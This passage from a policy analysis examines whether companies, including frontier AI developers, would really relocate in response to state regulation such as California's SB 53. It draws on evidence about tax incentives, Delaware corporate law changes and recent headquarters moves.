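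Texas required the tax break to be a determining factor in each company's decision to invest there, so companies had to say that it was, whether or not that was true. In a separate article about the programme, Jensen (2017) wrote that most of the companies had been planning to come to Texas anyway. School districts approved the tax breaks, which the state ultimately paid for, and could ask companies for payments in return. These payments often exceeded 40 percent of the tax benefit. A company that paid that much and still invested probably did not need the full tax break to choose Texas.

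Jensen's estimate depends partly on the judgement of experts he did not name. The Texas Observer reported that one critic, Dale Craymer, complained that this made the study hard to assess. Jensen replied that few people knew the programme well and that they could lose their jobs if he named them. A 2016 Texas Senate report gives his conclusion some independent support. It found that most of the wind farms in the programme had probably chosen Texas for its separate electricity grid and state-financed transmission lines, and that many of the factories were near ports, pipelines and refineries.

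If Bartik's range applied to Meta, Walmart and OpenAI, we would expect fewer than one of the three to have been ready to leave. This is only a starting point, because most incentives are for new investments and these companies were already established. Moving an established laboratory is harder than choosing a site for a new factory, so the share of companies ready to move their headquarters may be lower than Bartik's range suggests. The share ready to move their legal homes may be higher, because changing a charter costs little.

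A state may also overestimate what it would lose. Slattery and Zidar (2020) found some evidence that attracting a company with tax incentives creates jobs directly, but no strong evidence that it increases growth in the wider state or local economy. Frontier developers could be an exception, because researchers seem to benefit a lot from working near one another. But a state needs better evidence than a company's own forecast to expect that hundreds of other businesses would follow its headquarters elsewhere.

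### Successful threats and quiet moves

A count based on public statements will miss many successful threats. If a developer privately tells a legislator that it will leave, and the legislator weakens the bill, the public may see only an amendment. Delaware's governor released some emails about the state's 2025 corporate law and withheld others, so the public record is incomplete even in that well-documented case.

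It is also hard to know whether a concession worked. Santistevan, Mencher and Dunshee (2026), lawyers at Cooley, think the law eased the main concern driving some companies away from Delaware. Foley & Lardner found that public companies were still leaving at about the same pace through the first quarter of 2026. Both may be right, since some boards had other reasons to leave and others may have stayed because of the law. We can't tell from the overall pace what Meta would have done without the law.

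Other companies leave without first threatening to. Public Storage announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Glendale, near Los Angeles, to a suburb of Dallas. A California law on self-storage rents had taken effect the month before. Legislators had proposed price caps, but after heavy lobbying by the industry's association, which Public Storage helps fund, they reduced the bill to a requirement to disclose rent increases. The company cited Texas's "depth of talent and innovation" and did not blame the law.

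Public Storage left California soon after a strict bill became a milder disclosure law, which resembles the move that opponents of SB 53 had predicted, but the company's growth had moved well before the law took effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company had advertised corporate jobs in both Glendale and Dallas for years and had filled most of the new ones in Texas. A frontier developer could also shift its growth by hiring mainly in Seattle or New York, and no one would have a threat to count until its headquarters moved, if it ever did.

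Small companies have even less reason to announce a threat, because few legislators would change a law to keep them. Digital Brands Group, a clothing company with $7.4 million in annual revenue, moved from Vernon, near Los Angeles, to a suburb of Austin in 2026. Its new building is two thirds larger for the same rent, and its payroll and sales taxes are lower. Its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that it was "the easiest math you'll ever do". Moving removed a large part of these costs because, unlike the cost of SB 53, they depended on where the company had its premises.

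The newspaper reports that 533 more companies left California than arrived in 2023, the latest year with figures. The counting rule would exclude most of them because they named no trigger. It also excludes companies that moved because of something another state did. Bohn and colleagues found that California's taxes and regulation changed little between 2011 and 2021, while most other states reduced theirs. A company that left because of those reductions was responding to Texas or Florida, and California could not have kept it by dropping a new bill.

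Startups founded in other states instead of California are the hardest to count. The same study's corrected figures show that California gained 23,800 new headquarters between 2011 and 2021 and lost a net 1,250 through relocation. If entrepreneurs had started about 5 percent fewer, the state would have lost as many headquarters as it did through relocation. Fewer jobs would have been lost at first, because new headquarters start with few employees, but one of the missing companies might have become a company like OpenAI.
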